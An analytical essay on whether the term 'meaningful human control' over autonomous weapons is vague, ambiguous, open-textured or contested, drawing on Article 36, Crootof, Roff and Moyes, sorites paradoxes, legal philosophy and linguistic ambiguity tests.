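# Vagueness, ambiguity and contestedness in the term "meaningful human control"

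## The phrase and the different complaints against it

Many states and campaigners use the phrase "meaningful human control" for the human involvement that must remain in every use of a weapon, however much a machine does. The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once a person has activated them. It has been used since 2013 and is still current. On 18 November 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, published a statement, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), warning states to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

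Critics often object that "meaningful human control" is too vague to serve as a rule. They do not all mean the same fault, and whether better drafting would help depends on which one they mean.

### Autonomous weapons and the law on attacks

The definition of an autonomous weapon system given above is close to common ground. *Filling the Empty Box* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2019) notes that the US Department of Defense and the ICRC both count a weapon as autonomous only if it can select and engage targets without human intervention, though their wording differs slightly. Armies already own weapons that meet this definition or come close. The paper's examples include Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS, which protect an area from incoming rockets and shells while a person supervises and can abort the attack, and loitering weapons, which spend long periods over an area searching for targets.

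All weapons fall under international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, and three of its duties apply directly to attacks. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at the former. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take constant care to spare civilians, for instance by checking what the target is.

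IHL does not explicitly require human control, as the legal scholar Lena Trabucco notes in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. It requires every weapon to comply with existing duties. Supporters of meaningful human control therefore want either a new rule or an explicit statement of one they think the law already implies, and either would have to be put into words.

### Where the phrase came from

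In March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, assured the House of Lords that the operation of weapons systems would always be under human control. But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who then decides whether to attack. The note said it would be "only a small technical step" from there to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensors. It considered this entirely legal, provided that the controlling system could be shown to assess the principles of IHL properly and follow the rules of engagement.

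Article 36, a British organisation that works on legal controls to prevent harm from weapons, set the two statements side by side in *Killer Robots* (2013), published on 23 April 2013, the day the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London. In the press release, *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013), it said British policy contained contradictions and ambiguities. It went further in the paper, where it said the policy needed more detail "if it is not to be so ambiguous as to be meaningless".

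The phrase was originally meant to fix unclear wording. "Human control" could cover almost anything, because nobody envisaged a weapon so independent that no human would set any of the parameters of its mission. Article 36 added "meaningful" to exclude such minimal control. Critics now make much the same complaint about the longer phrase.

Article 36 did give the phrase some content. It held that the people who plan and launch an attack need adequate information about the target area, the reasons for attacking a particular object, the aims of the mission and the effects the weapon will have there. A human operator must start the attack by a positive action, and the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. Humans must also have control over each individual attack. One attack may include several objects, but on this view control stops being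 meaningful when a weapon carries out a series of attacks that each require a new assessment of the target and its surroundings. In a briefing two years later, Article 36 (2015) said more bluntly that control must, at a minimum, involve more than a person pressing a button when a computer prompts them.

This list of requirements was "not necessarily limited to" those named, and it left open how much information is adequate. Article 36 knew this and wanted a robust definition to be the central focus of efforts to prohibit fully autonomous weapons. The phrase then spread faster than the list. UNIDIR, the UN's research institute for disarmament, observed that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks" and interpreting the rest differently.

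The phrase's looseness probably helped it spread. Amoroso and Tamburrini credit it with a "constructive ambiguity" that might bridge the positions of different governments. It is also easy to understand, and it let diplomats avoid the long dispute over where automation ends and autonomy begins. These qualities are useful in an opening proposal, but their value is more doubtful in a rule that an officer has to apply.

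### What the word "meaningful" is for

In April 2016 Heather Roff, a researcher at Oxford and Arizona State University, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 wrote a briefing paper for diplomats meeting in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty that gives states their main forum on autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016) bases the requirement for meaningful human control on two premises. The first is that people broadly find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a human who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without clearly understanding what is happening, does not exercise control in any substantive sense.

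The premises exclude two extremes and leave open everything between them. Roff and Moyes treat "meaningful" mainly as a sign that the concept still needs defining within that range, and that states and others must define it together. They often write just "human control" for the same idea. They think diplomats who fixate on the adjective have generally failed to see that it only marks work to be done.

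The word "meaningful" marks a standard still to be defined, much as "rent to be agreed" does in a draft lease. Critics who complain that it contains no precise standard are misreading it. Roff and Moyes have a good answer to that complaint, but their answer is weaker against the worry that the standard will never be defined. If states adopted the phrase without defining it, they would have bound themselves to very little beyond the two premises. Three years after the briefing, Amoroso and Tamburrini still judged the requirement "little more than an empty box".

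They did start to fill it. Control over a technology improves, they argue, when

- the technology is predictable, reliable and transparent;
- the user has accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the setting;
- a human acts in time and somebody or something can still intervene in time;
- people are accountable to a certain standard.

All of these come in degrees, so the requirement becomes *sufficient* predictability, *sufficient* confidence in the information and so on. Roff and Moyes admit that the level of sufficiency may be hard to specify in detail. The list gives a drafter the factors to consider but does not yet set a threshold for any of them.

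Their open questions are of different kinds. They ask whether the control is supposed to be over the technology or over the wider situation in which people use it, which is a question about what speakers mean. They also ask whether a fundamental threshold separates acceptable technologies from unacceptable ones, which presupposes a single meaning and asks how much control is enough. They add that the answers will often be political, since different actors will prefer different boundaries according to their wider interests. That kind of disagreement could persist even if everyone were clear about the other two questions.

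### Five ways for a word to leave a question open

In everyday speech, "vague" means short on useful detail. Somebody who promises to be home "later" is being vague, even though the word itself is easy to understand. Philosophers use "vague" much more narrowly and have other names for other faults. The umbrella term for all these faults is "indeterminacy", which covers any way in which a term can fail to settle whether it applies.

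American law also uses "vagueness" for several different problems with meaning. Courts can strike down a statute as "void for vagueness" if its wording leaves people unable to tell what it forbids. In *Vagueness in law and language* (1994), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron distinguished three of these problems: ambiguity, vagueness and contestability. *Seeing sense* (Durant, 2018) applies a similar division to the general vocabulary of law. The division also suits "meaningful human control" if we add generality, which people often mistake for vagueness, and open texture, which matters because weapons technology keeps changing.

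Unlike the others, generality is harmless in itself. A general term covers many different things under one meaning, as "vehicle" covers both cars and bicycles. A sign that requires all vehicles to stop at a level crossing is clear to both drivers and cyclists. Generality is a problem only when the reader needs to know more, and adding detail fixes it. A rule that requires human control of missiles, drones and mines is general, but that alone is not a fault.

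Philosophers widely agree that a term is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*. Waldron uses the word "blue" as an example. Most people will hesitate over whether to call certain patches of turquoise or lavender blue, even though they can see the patches well enough, and measuring the wavelength of the light would not end the hesitation. In Durant's summary of Waldron's definition, the person who cannot decide attributes the difficulty to the word's meaning rather than to a lack of information.

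In arguments about armies, it is easy to mistake missing facts for vague wording. Britain's rules of engagement were confidential in 2013, as Article 36 complained, so an outsider might well have lacked the facts to say how much control British operators had. The wording may be vague as well, but the secrecy is not evidence of that.

A term is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct meanings, as "bank" has in "river bank" and "savings bank". Each meaning may be precise, but the listener has to work out which one the speaker intends. Context usually makes this clear immediately. Ambiguity causes more trouble when the meanings are related, because two people can then talk for a long time before noticing that they mean different things. If "control" has several related senses, delegates could all endorse human control while supporting different policies.

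"Open texture" is the philosopher Friedrich Waismann's name for the standing possibility that an unforeseen kind of case will fall neither clearly inside nor clearly outside even a well-defined term. The word "mother" seemed well defined until doctors learned to place an embryo from one woman's egg in another woman's womb. The older definitions didn't settle whether the mother was the woman who supplied the egg or the woman who gave birth, because the two had always been the same person. Waismann described open texture as something like the possibility of vagueness, and one can argue that it needs no separate name, since a word with possible borderline cases is already vague. The difference still matters to treaty drafters, because they can discuss and vote on a known borderline case but not on one that nobody has thought of.

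The last kind is about values. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described essentially contested concepts, which are concepts of value whose proper use people dispute endlessly and reasonably. Waldron works through Gallie's example of democracy. One can explain democracy as government by elected representatives or, just as plausibly, as direct participation by citizens. "Democracy" is also a term of approval, so people want whatever deserves the name to be promoted. As a result, rival political principles develop over time, all called democracy. Each worked-out account of the disputed concept is called a conception.

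When two people discover that one meant a river bank and the other a savings bank, the ambiguity is resolved and they have nothing left to argue about. The dispute over democracy is not a case of ambiguity, because a believer in representative government and a believer in direct participation can understand each other completely and still disagree about what is valuable about democracy.

A term can have several of these features at once. "Democracy" is vague as well as contested, because nobody can say exactly what share of adults must have the vote before a country qualifies. Showing that "meaningful human control" has one of these faults therefore does not show that it lacks the others.

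### Why the diagnosis matters

Suppose a program proposes targets and an officer approves each one after studying it for half a minute. Four people complain that "meaningful human control" is too vague to settle whether the officer has it.

One critic knows what control is but cannot say whether half a minute is long enough for an officer to approve a target. Another asks whether the phrase refers to the officer's control over this attack or the commander's control over the whole operation, which may be firm even if the officer's is not. A lawyer accepts the answer for today's program but worries that some later system will fit none of the categories in the rule. The last critic understands the phrase and thinks control exists so that a human being takes moral responsibility for each decision to kill. In this critic's view, an officer who approves targets at that rate does not take that responsibility,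 even if the attacks turn out to be lawful and accurate. A colleague who values control only as a safeguard against error would be satisfied with the same record.

The usual legal remedy for the worry about half a minute is to draw a line. People mature gradually, but a statute that sets the age of majority at eighteen gives an answer for every citizen whose date of birth is known, though the answer is somewhat arbitrary near the line. Drafters can remedy a double meaning by using two expressions instead of one, or by saying which meaning they intend. Durant explains that legal drafters treat vagueness and ambiguity differently. They make great efforts to avoid ambiguity because a judge who has to choose between two meanings may seem to be encroaching on the legislature's role, whereas judges may acceptably fill in what a vague word leaves open.

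A definition seems less able to help with the other two complaints. Its drafters can only provide for cases they can imagine. And if people disagree about what control is for, a definition that favours one side may just shift the dispute from what the phrase means to whether to accept the definition.

This division into curable and incurable complaints is plausible, but it may not always hold. Contested words do acquire fixed meanings in law, and Durant notes that legal interpretation can override their contestability, at least for the purposes of that setting. Drafters can also plan for surprises by arranging to revise a text at intervals. Conversely, a vague boundary may stay vague if governments cannot agree where to draw it, or it may not need to be made precise. Article 36 pointed out in 2013 that there is no way of explaining where the tipping point of proportionality lies. Commanders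 must still judge it, and Article 36 took this as a reason to keep the judgement with humans.

We therefore need to establish which complaints against "meaningful human control" are correct, and which of those would remain if the term were specified further. States in Geneva have been trying to specify it by writing definitions, criteria, thresholds and lists of measures.

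## Borderline cases: how much control is enough

Critics who cannot say whether half a minute gives an officer meaningful human control are right to call the phrase vague, in the strict sense philosophers use. The phrase has clear cases at both ends. In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, Crootof (2016) describes a well-trained, informed person who monitors and approves everything a weapon does. That person clearly has control, while a poorly trained person who pushes a button whenever a red light comes on clearly does not. Crootof finds a wide grey area between them. Learning more about an officer's screen, training and workload will not necessarily settle the cases in that area.

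Nearly every useful term has borderline cases, so finding some in "meaningful human control" doesn't show that the term is defective. It is harder to tell whether those cases stop a lawyer or a weapon designer from using it.

### Taking away one second at a time

Imagine a weapon that selects a lorry, shows an operator a live picture of it and attacks after 120 seconds unless the operator vetoes the attack. The operator is trained and alert, and the radio link works. Suppose everyone agrees that this is meaningful human control. Now suppose that only the time allowed for a veto changes.

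1. An operator with 120 seconds has meaningful control.
2. If an operator with 120 seconds has it, so does an operator with 119.
3. If an operator with 119 seconds has it, so does an operator with 118.
4. The same holds for each further second, down to the step from one second to none.
5. Therefore an operator with no time at all has meaningful control.

The conclusion is false, because nobody can veto an attack in zero seconds. Yet the starting point seems true, and so does each of the 120 steps, since losing one second hardly seems enough to eliminate meaningful control. Philosophers call this a sorites paradox, from the Greek word for a heap. The original puzzle involved removing grains of wheat, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) notes that Eubulides, in the fourth century BC, is usually credited with it.

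Each second matters more near the end, since going from two seconds to one halves the operator's time. Using smaller steps avoids this problem. In hundredths of a second, the argument has 12,000 steps, and no operator would notice any one of them.

The argument also works in reverse. If an operator with no time lacks control, and one extra second never makes the difference, then 120 seconds is not enough either. A government that wants loose rules could use the first version, and a campaigner who wants strict rules could use the reversed one.

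If 120 seconds is enough time for meaningful human control and zero is not, then by elementary arithmetic there must be a smallest whole number of seconds that is enough. But nobody who uses the term has such a number in mind, and it is hard to see what could have determined one.

### Where the argument goes wrong

Most philosophers who work on vagueness think the argument contains a mistake. They disagree about what the mistake is, and their answers have different consequences for anyone who needs a line between enough control and too little.

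Epistemicists, most famously Timothy Williamson, accept that there is a last sufficient second. They hold that one of the 120 steps is false and that vagueness is a kind of ignorance, since we cannot know which one. Williamson holds that the boundary depends on how all speakers are disposed to use the words, and that we cannot know all those dispositions or how they determine the boundary. Suppose the last sufficient number is 43. Somebody who judges that 43 seconds is enough is right only by luck, because they could easily have made the same judgement about 42 and been wrong. To know that a time is enough, one needs a margin for error, meaning that slightly shorter times must also be enough.

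If epistemicists are right, nobody can find the line through field trials, opinion surveys or expert testimony. A treaty that sets the minimum at 45 seconds may put the line in the wrong place, and nobody will ever be able to show that it did. A designer should therefore stay well outside the doubtful range. Many philosophers find the theory hard to believe because it implies that ordinary, careless usage has fixed an exact boundary that no speaker can discover.

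Supervaluationists, following Kit Fine's 1975 work, say instead that usage has left the cut-off undecided, so there are many acceptable ways to make the phrase precise. Suppose these put the cut-off at different points between 20 and 80 seconds. Then "A hundred seconds is enough" is true because it is true on all of them, "Ten seconds is enough" is false because it is false on all of them, and "Fifty seconds is enough" is neither because it is true on some and false on others. The claim that one second never matters is false, because every acceptable way of making the phrase precise has a cut-off, even though no particular second is the cut-off on all of them.

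Supervaluationism suits lawyers rather well. A drafter can choose 45 seconds without changing the meaning of the phrase, but choosing ten would change it. The theory also has the odd consequence that "there is a last sufficient second" is true although no statement that names the second is true.

Degree theorists think that truth comes in degrees. If the truth value of "this many seconds is enough" falls evenly from 1 at 120 seconds to 0 at 0 seconds, it is 0.5 at 60 seconds. In Jan Łukasiewicz's logic, an "if" statement falls short of complete truth by however much its second half is less true than its first. Each step in the argument then has a truth value of 119/120, or about 0.992, which explains why every step looks fine. But the 120 shortfalls add up to 1, enough to take us from a true statement to a false one.

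Degrees of truth may appeal to a designer because they treat extra time as an improvement throughout the range, instead of only at one threshold. But the numbers need a justification. We can't infer from the phrase "meaningful human control" that truth falls evenly as time decreases, or what it means for a statement to be 0.7 true. A tribunal also has to decide whether a commander broke the rule, so somebody must still choose the value that counts as compliance.

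None of these theories sets a numerical threshold that a lawyer could use, but each rules out the conclusion that an operator with no time has control. A delegate who says that a phrase without a sharp boundary excludes nothing is making the sorites mistake, because we can be sure that the person with the red light lacks meaningful control without knowing where control begins.

### Borderline cases of borderline cases

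The paradox recurs if a drafter draws two lines instead of one. The rule could recognise cases with clearly enough time, cases with clearly too little, and doubtful cases in between that need a senior officer's separate approval. But "clearly" is also vague. If an operator with 120 seconds clearly has enough time, one second less can hardly make the case doubtful, and repeating this step leads to the conclusion that an operator with no time clearly has enough.

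The boundaries of a borderline range can themselves be unclear, which philosophers call higher-order vagueness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that twilight is the borderline between day and night, and we are just as unsure when twilight begins. The range of 20 to 80 seconds in the supervaluationist example has the same problem, since nobody could say why it ends at 80 and not 81.

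Some philosophers, including Crispin Wright, think higher-order vagueness is an illusion. They point out that ordinary speakers never mention borderline cases of borderline cases. Defenders reply that such phrases make perfect sense, but people avoid them because they are confusing.

A drafter doesn't have to wait for the outcome. Extra zones can make a rule's vagueness less harmful, though they won't make the rule exact unless someone stipulates where each zone begins. If a doubtful case only leads to review by a second officer, misjudging whether the case was doubtful matters much less than misjudging whether the attack was lawful.

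### When several scales count at once

The lorry example is artificial because only the veto time changes. In practice, the area a weapon searches, how long it searches, what it may attack, and what its operator knows all seem to affect how much control the operator has.

The philosopher William Alston distinguished two kinds of vagueness that are relevant to how much control is enough. A word has vagueness of degree when it depends on a single scale with no fixed cut-off, as "middle-aged" depends on age. A word has combinatory vagueness when several conditions count towards it and nobody has settled which combinations are enough. Alston's example was "religion". Belief in gods, ritual, prayer and a moral code all count towards it, and some traditions have several of these but not all.

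"Meaningful human control" has both kinds. Crootof collects several lists of its requirements, which overlap but differ. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group that campaigns against autonomous weapons, asked for full awareness of the target area, active thought with time to deliberate, and a means of stopping the attack quickly. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, asked for informed and conscious decisions, enough information to ensure that the attack is lawful, and a tested weapon with trained operators. In 2016 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) put more weight on limits to the weapon's task, its targets, its surroundings, and the area and time in which it operates.

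Two invented weapons show why this matters. The scores out of ten are invented too, and a higher score means more control.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Time to veto | 90 seconds (9) | 10 seconds (2) |
| Area searched | 400 square kilometres (2) | 1 square kilometre (9) |
| Duration of search | 12 hours (2) | 15 minutes (9) |
| Permitted targets | Any military vehicle (3) | One model of radar (9) |
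| Operator's knowledge | Live video of each target, little knowledge of the area (7) | No live video, survey of the area that morning (5) |

A minimum veto time of 60 seconds would allow System A and forbid System B. A maximum area of ten square kilometres would forbid A and allow B. Adding up the scores gives A 23 points and B 34, so B seems to leave its operator more control. But somebody who thinks the chance to veto matters most could count that score five times, which would give A 59 points and B 42. The term "meaningful human control" does not specify which weights to use.

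Neither more facts about the weapons nor sharper lines on each scale would settle how to rank A and B. Two governments could agree exactly how many seconds count as long and how many square kilometres count as small, and still rank them differently. The weight given to each scale may depend on what people want control for, which is a separate dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same difficulty with colours. When two reddish patches differ in hue, brightness and saturation, we may be unable to say that either one is redder.

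Fixed weights might be unsuitable anyway, because the scales affect one another. Ten seconds to veto an attack may be plenty over empty sea but too little in a town. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* builds such connections into its framework, which divides control into several facets, including awareness, choice of weapon, control of the context and predictability. Awareness informs the choice of weapon and the limits on where and when to use it. Together, awareness and those limits make it possible to predict what the weapon will do. On that account, one cannot score the time to veto without knowing about the other scales.

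A drafter could set a minimum on every scale instead. This avoids having to weight the scales and gives definite answers, but it also means that no amount of care over the area and the target can make up for a short veto time, which supporters of System B would deny.

Some systems can be compared without weighting the scales. If System C is at least as good as A on every scale and better on one, C leaves its operator more control, and anyone who accepts A should accept C. States could therefore agree on which weapon leaves more control in many pairs without agreeing on a formula. Pairs like A and B are harder to compare because each system is better on a different scale.

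### Enough for what?

The linguist Christopher Kennedy's 2007 work on gradable adjectives suggests alternatives to the reading so far, in which "meaningful" seems to name a region near the top of a scale. Some adjectives, such as "tall", take their standard from the context. Others take it from an end of the scale. For example, a towel is wet if it has any appreciable water on it, and dry only if it has practically none.

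Article 36 added the adjective "meaningful" to exclude control that was real but minimal. The word could in principle work like "wet", which applies to anything with even a little moisture. We can say "completely meaningless", which suggests a zero point, and anything above zero would then count as meaningful. This reading would produce fewer borderline cases, but it would defeat the purpose of the phrase, since even one second in which to veto an attack would count as meaningful control.

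If "meaningful" works like "tall", its standard depends on context. The *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science*, drawing partly on Kennedy, says there is no absolute answer to whether a man of 180 centimetres is tall. In its example, the threshold for "tall" varies around 180 centimetres with a standard deviation of 5, so a man of 185 centimetres exceeds about 84 per cent of the possible thresholds. Researchers could ask officers how much veto time makes control meaningful and perhaps draw a similar curve. The curve would describe how officers use the phrase, but treaty negotiators would still have to decide where on it to draw the line.

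Stating the comparison doesn't remove the vagueness either. Some veto times would be borderline adequate even for a missile-defence system, just as some men are borderline tall for jockeys.

It seems better to read "meaningful" as "enough for a purpose". Suppose the purpose is to let the operator notice civilians near the target. Researchers could show operators recorded scenes and measure how often they spot a school bus. If operators spotted it 70 times in 100 with ten seconds and 95 times in 100 with thirty, the results would help show how much time is enough. Researchers could use the same test to find out whether a smaller area makes up for a shorter veto time. Somebody would still have to decide whether 95 in 100 is good enough, but that is an easier question than how much control is meaningful.

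Courts already settle borderline cases by looking at the law's purpose. In *Garner v Burr* (1950), Lawrence Burr had towed a chicken coop along a road on iron wheels, and the law required vehicles to have pneumatic tyres. A dictionary could not have settled whether the coop was a vehicle, since everyone in the case already knew what the word meant. The magistrates thought it was not a vehicle, but the appeal court held that it was, for the purposes of an act that protected roads from damage. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language*, the answer might have been different under a statute that taxed vehicles.

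There is some evidence against reading "meaningful" this way. Crootof reports that Article 36 preferred the word to "effective" and "sufficient" because it comes from an overarching principle rather than being driven by outcomes, and because it implies human meaning rather than something technical or bureaucratic. This is a reason not to reduce the standard to how many buses operators spot. But a principle can also supply a purpose, such as making sure a person has really considered whether to kill. Control can be enough or too little for that purpose, though whether it is enough would be much harder to measure.

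### What a fixed number would cure

If states agreed that an operator must have at least 60 seconds to veto an attack, an operator with 58 seconds would no longer be a borderline case. The rule would be partly arbitrary, because any reason for choosing 60 seconds would support 59 nearly as well.

That is not a serious objection by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a speaker cannot make "child" literally mean "person under eighteen" just by intending it, but that people do stipulate such meanings for special purposes. We judge a stipulation by whether it is simple, respects most existing usage and proves fruitful, not by whether it is true. A limit of 60 seconds is simple, and it respects usage if 60 lies in the doubtful range.

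The 60-second rule's fruitfulness is more doubtful. A manufacturer could comply by adding a 60-second delay during which the screen shows the operator nothing useful. An operator who knows the area thoroughly but has only 59 seconds would break the rule, even though one who knows nothing about it would comply with 61. The rule would also forbid defences against rockets that land within a minute of launch. Drafters could set a separate limit for those defences, and then others for ships, towns and night attacks, but for each exception they would again have to compare the different scales, which the single number was supposed to avoid.

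The 60-second figure also needs definitions. The 60 seconds might start when the target appears on the screen or when the operator notices it, and operators notice things gradually. Crootof sees the same pattern in the CNAS list. States that adopted it would argue about "informed decisions", "sufficient information" and "proper training" instead of "meaningful" and "control". Crootof still considers this progress, and it probably is, because one can test how well a crew has been trained.

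### Crootof's floor

Crootof would leave most of the grey area open. Governments often find it easier to agree on a vague principle and work out its content later, and a flexible term can adapt to weapons that do not exist yet. Existing law already contains similarly vague rules against weapons that are indiscriminate by nature and weapons that cause superfluous injury. Both rules are clear in extreme cases but leave room for honest disagreement about the cases in between. For example, campaigners argued that the first rule already outlawed anti-personnel landmines, and the United States answered that "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves, were not unlawful as such.

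Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that develop or acquire a weapon to check whether international law forbids its use. (The campaigning organisation Article 36 has the same name.) Crootof suggests that states could consider meaningful human control in these reviews, so that their practice would gradually make the concept more concrete.

The proposal sets one limit, an "interpretative floor", under which nobody may interpret meaningful human control in a way that undermines distinction, proportionality or precautions. Crootof mainly objects to ICRAC's list, because requiring full awareness of the target area and a means of calling off every attack would make many weapons in use illegal. CNAS had already remarked that people have lacked perfect awareness of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown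 rock. Crootof also imagines a commander choosing between a precision-guided munition and a piloted bomber. The bomber may leave a human in closer control, but the munition may need less explosive force and so kill fewer civilians. A definition that required the commander to send the bomber could therefore lead to more deaths among the civilians whom the law is meant to protect.

"Floor" is slightly misleading, because the proposal excludes definitions that require too much control and so works more like a ceiling. It sets no minimum, so it can't be used to decide whether an operator needs 20 seconds or 80. Any minimum would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from the duties themselves, since a commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will hit can hardly comply with them.

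Crootof also goes further than the duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions, ending the article by rejecting any definition that puts human control ahead of the safety of soldiers and civilians. Those duties mainly protect civilians, and a state could reasonably accept some extra danger to its own troops in return for more human control. The argument about civilians is stronger, but it applies only where the weapon with less human control actually does less harm.

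### Whether the law should leave the line open

Defenders of the phrase often reply that "reasonable" and "excessive" work well in law despite being vague. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a legal standard must have precise boundaries, since IHL's rule of proportionality depends on the word "excessive".

In *Clarity, Thoughtfulness, and the Rule of Law*, Waldron points out that the uncertainty in words like "reasonable" comes from the value judgement they call for, so they are not vague in the philosophers' sense. Telling people to act reasonably may respect their intelligence more than giving them a number would, since it asks them to think about what they are doing. But officials who later enforce the rule may judge the same conduct differently. An officer could be confident of having enough control at the time and later learn that a tribunal disagrees.

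Legal philosophers have also debated whether vagueness in the strict sense is ever useful. In *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication*, Endicott (1997) argued that no legal system can eliminate it and that the resulting uncertainty is not trivial. In 2005 Endicott argued that vagueness can also be valuable. Precise rules guide people better and make disputes easier to resolve, but they can be arbitrary in a way that defeats their purpose, as with the ignorant operator who has 61 seconds. A vague standard can let a judge follow the law's purpose.

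Roy Sorensen, an epistemicist, had already taken the opposite view in 2001, arguing that vagueness has no function in law. He thinks people confuse vagueness with generality, which is useful, and overlook the difference between *relative* borderline cases, which better evidence can settle, and *absolute* ones, which no evidence can. It makes sense for legislators to leave relative cases to judges, who will have more evidence, but there is no point in passing on an absolute case because nobody can discover the answer.

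Sorensen adds that such cases make judges insincere. An abstract for a talk at the University of Pennsylvania uses the example of Michael Jackson's bail in 2004. If three million dollars was a borderline case of "excessive bail", nobody could know whether it was excessive. A judge had to give an answer anyway, although anyone else could decline to answer.

Lanius, in *Has Vagueness Really No Function in Law?*, concedes that much of the value credited to vagueness comes from generality. But Lanius denies that judges have to lie, because a verdict also settles the legal position and sometimes makes new law, besides reporting a fact. Legislators can save time by leaving hard cases open, and judges can use the discretion to take account of unforeseen circumstances. Lanius also discusses a related point from Asgeirsson, another legal philosopher. In an absolute borderline case, the judge stops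 asking whether something *is* excessive and asks whether it *should count* as excessive. A judge who has the details of the case may be well placed to answer that, even though there was no fact to discover.

This seems a good reply to Sorensen. For meaningful human control, though, much of the benefit comes from relative borderline cases. Whether an operator can assess a lorry in 40 seconds may be unclear to negotiators in Geneva and fairly clear after a month of trials. Asgeirsson also thinks that Endicott attributes to vagueness some benefits that come from "incommensurate multidimensionality", which is close to what Alston called combinatory vagueness. Systems A and B support this. The best reason to leave the phrase open is that the right balance between veto time, area and target varies between operations. A blurred cut-off on each scale adds little to the flexibility this requires.

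Both sides cite the US Supreme Court's 1955 order that schools end racial segregation "with all deliberate speed". Sorensen thinks the phrase was useful because later courts would know more about each school district. Lanius thinks it was useful because it gave schools and judges real discretion. Many Southern districts used that discretion to delay integration for more than a decade.

They could not delay forever, because federal courts eventually ordered them to integrate at once. The CCW has no court that could give such an order. If a treaty required meaningful human control without further detail, each state would first interpret the phrase when reviewing its own weapons, so a government that had just bought System B would decide whether ten seconds was enough.

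## Several senses of control

If "control" has more than one meaning, "meaningful human control" is ambiguous as well as vague. One government may think that people control a weapon if they can stop it, and another that they control it if they have decided where it can go and what it can hit. A treaty that gave every operator at least 60 seconds for a veto would set a limit only for the first meaning, and the two governments could still mean different things by "control". Drafters therefore need to know which meaning they are setting limits for.

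### How linguists test for ambiguity

Ambiguity is easy to confuse with generality. The linguists Zwicky and Sadock, in *Ambiguity Tests and How to Fail Them*, give the example "My sister is the Ruritanian Secretary of State". This sentence is general because it leaves out whether the sister is older or younger than the speaker, and whether she inherited the post or earned it. "They saw her duck" is ambiguous because it could describe seeing a bird or seeing a woman lower her head. People can understand both sentences in more than one way, so a difference in understanding doesn't prove ambiguity.

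One test for ambiguity is whether a speaker can apply a word to something in one sense and deny it in another without contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) compares "That bank isn't a bank", which could be true of a riverside, with "She is an aunt but she isn't an aunt", which can't be true of anybody. The second sentence is a contradiction because "aunt" has one meaning, which covers both a mother's sister and a father's sister.

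Another test is to apply the word once to two things. Colours can be light and so can feathers, but "The colours and the feathers are light" sounds like a pun, because "light" has to mean "pale" and "not heavy" at once. Zwicky and Sadock's example is "Morton and Oliver tossed down their lunches". This can mean that both men ate quickly or that both threw their food on the ground, but it can't mean that Morton did one and Oliver the other, except as a joke. General words allow this mixing, so "Ann and Bob each visited an aunt" is fine if Ann saw her mother's sister and Bob his father's.

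### What the tests show about "control"

Suppose a crew launches a loitering munition to search 20 square kilometres of desert for 40 minutes. It attacks the first radar whose signals match a list in its memory. It has no data link, so after launch nobody can watch it, redirect it or call it off.

"It was under control when it hit the radar, and it wasn't" sounds contradictory, but it makes sense once the speaker explains that the crew had confined the munition to the desert and that nobody could have stopped it. No such explanation makes sense of the sentence about the aunt.

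"The crew controlled the munition and didn't control it" can be true even if "control" has only one meaning, so it is weaker evidence of ambiguity than it seems. Control is always over something and at some time, but speakers often leave these details out. The crew controlled which area the munition could strike but not which radar it selected, and the apparent contradiction disappears once we specify this. Similarly, "the hotel is near and it isn't" makes sense if the hotel is near the station and far from the beach, without "near" needing two meanings.

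A fair test of whether "control" has more than one sense has to keep the person, the thing controlled and the time the same. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) suggest such a case in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They note that the actions of people on potent drugs are under the causal control of their minds, but not under the rational control that makes people responsible. So we could say that a heavily drugged operator controlled a munition for its whole flight and yet was never in control of it. These two claims don't contradict each other, even though they concern the same operator, munition and time, which is better evidence that "control" has at least two senses.

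The conjunction test suggests the opposite. "The crew controlled one munition by radio and the other by choosing its search area" doesn't sound like a pun, so "control" is more like "aunt" than "light".

But Zwicky and Sadock explain why the conjunction test can miss an ambiguity when one meaning includes the other. "Dog" can mean any dog or only a male one. If I saw a male dog and Harold saw a female one, "I saw a dog, and so did Harold" is true in the wide sense, so we can't use the sentence to test for the narrow sense. "Control" has the same problem. Steering a munition and limiting its search area are both ways of getting it to do what one wants. A wide sense that covers both would make the sentence about the crew acceptable even if a narrower sense also exists.

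Polysemous words, which have several related meanings, are harder to test for ambiguity. Aristotle's example is "healthy". A person is healthy by having health, and a diet by producing it. Yet "He is healthy and so is the food he prepares" sounds normal. Many theorists conclude that the tests don't work for polysemy. Liebesman and Magidor (2022), in *Ambiguity Tests, Polysemy, and Copredication*, think this conclusion is too quick. A sentence tests a word only if it forces the word to take two meanings, which is often hard to establish. "The book on the shelf is a bestseller" seems to be about both a physical copy and a text. But on their account, a text is on a shelf when a copy of it is, so "book" may have one meaning throughout. They defend the tests but admit that carrying them out may be much harder than people thought.

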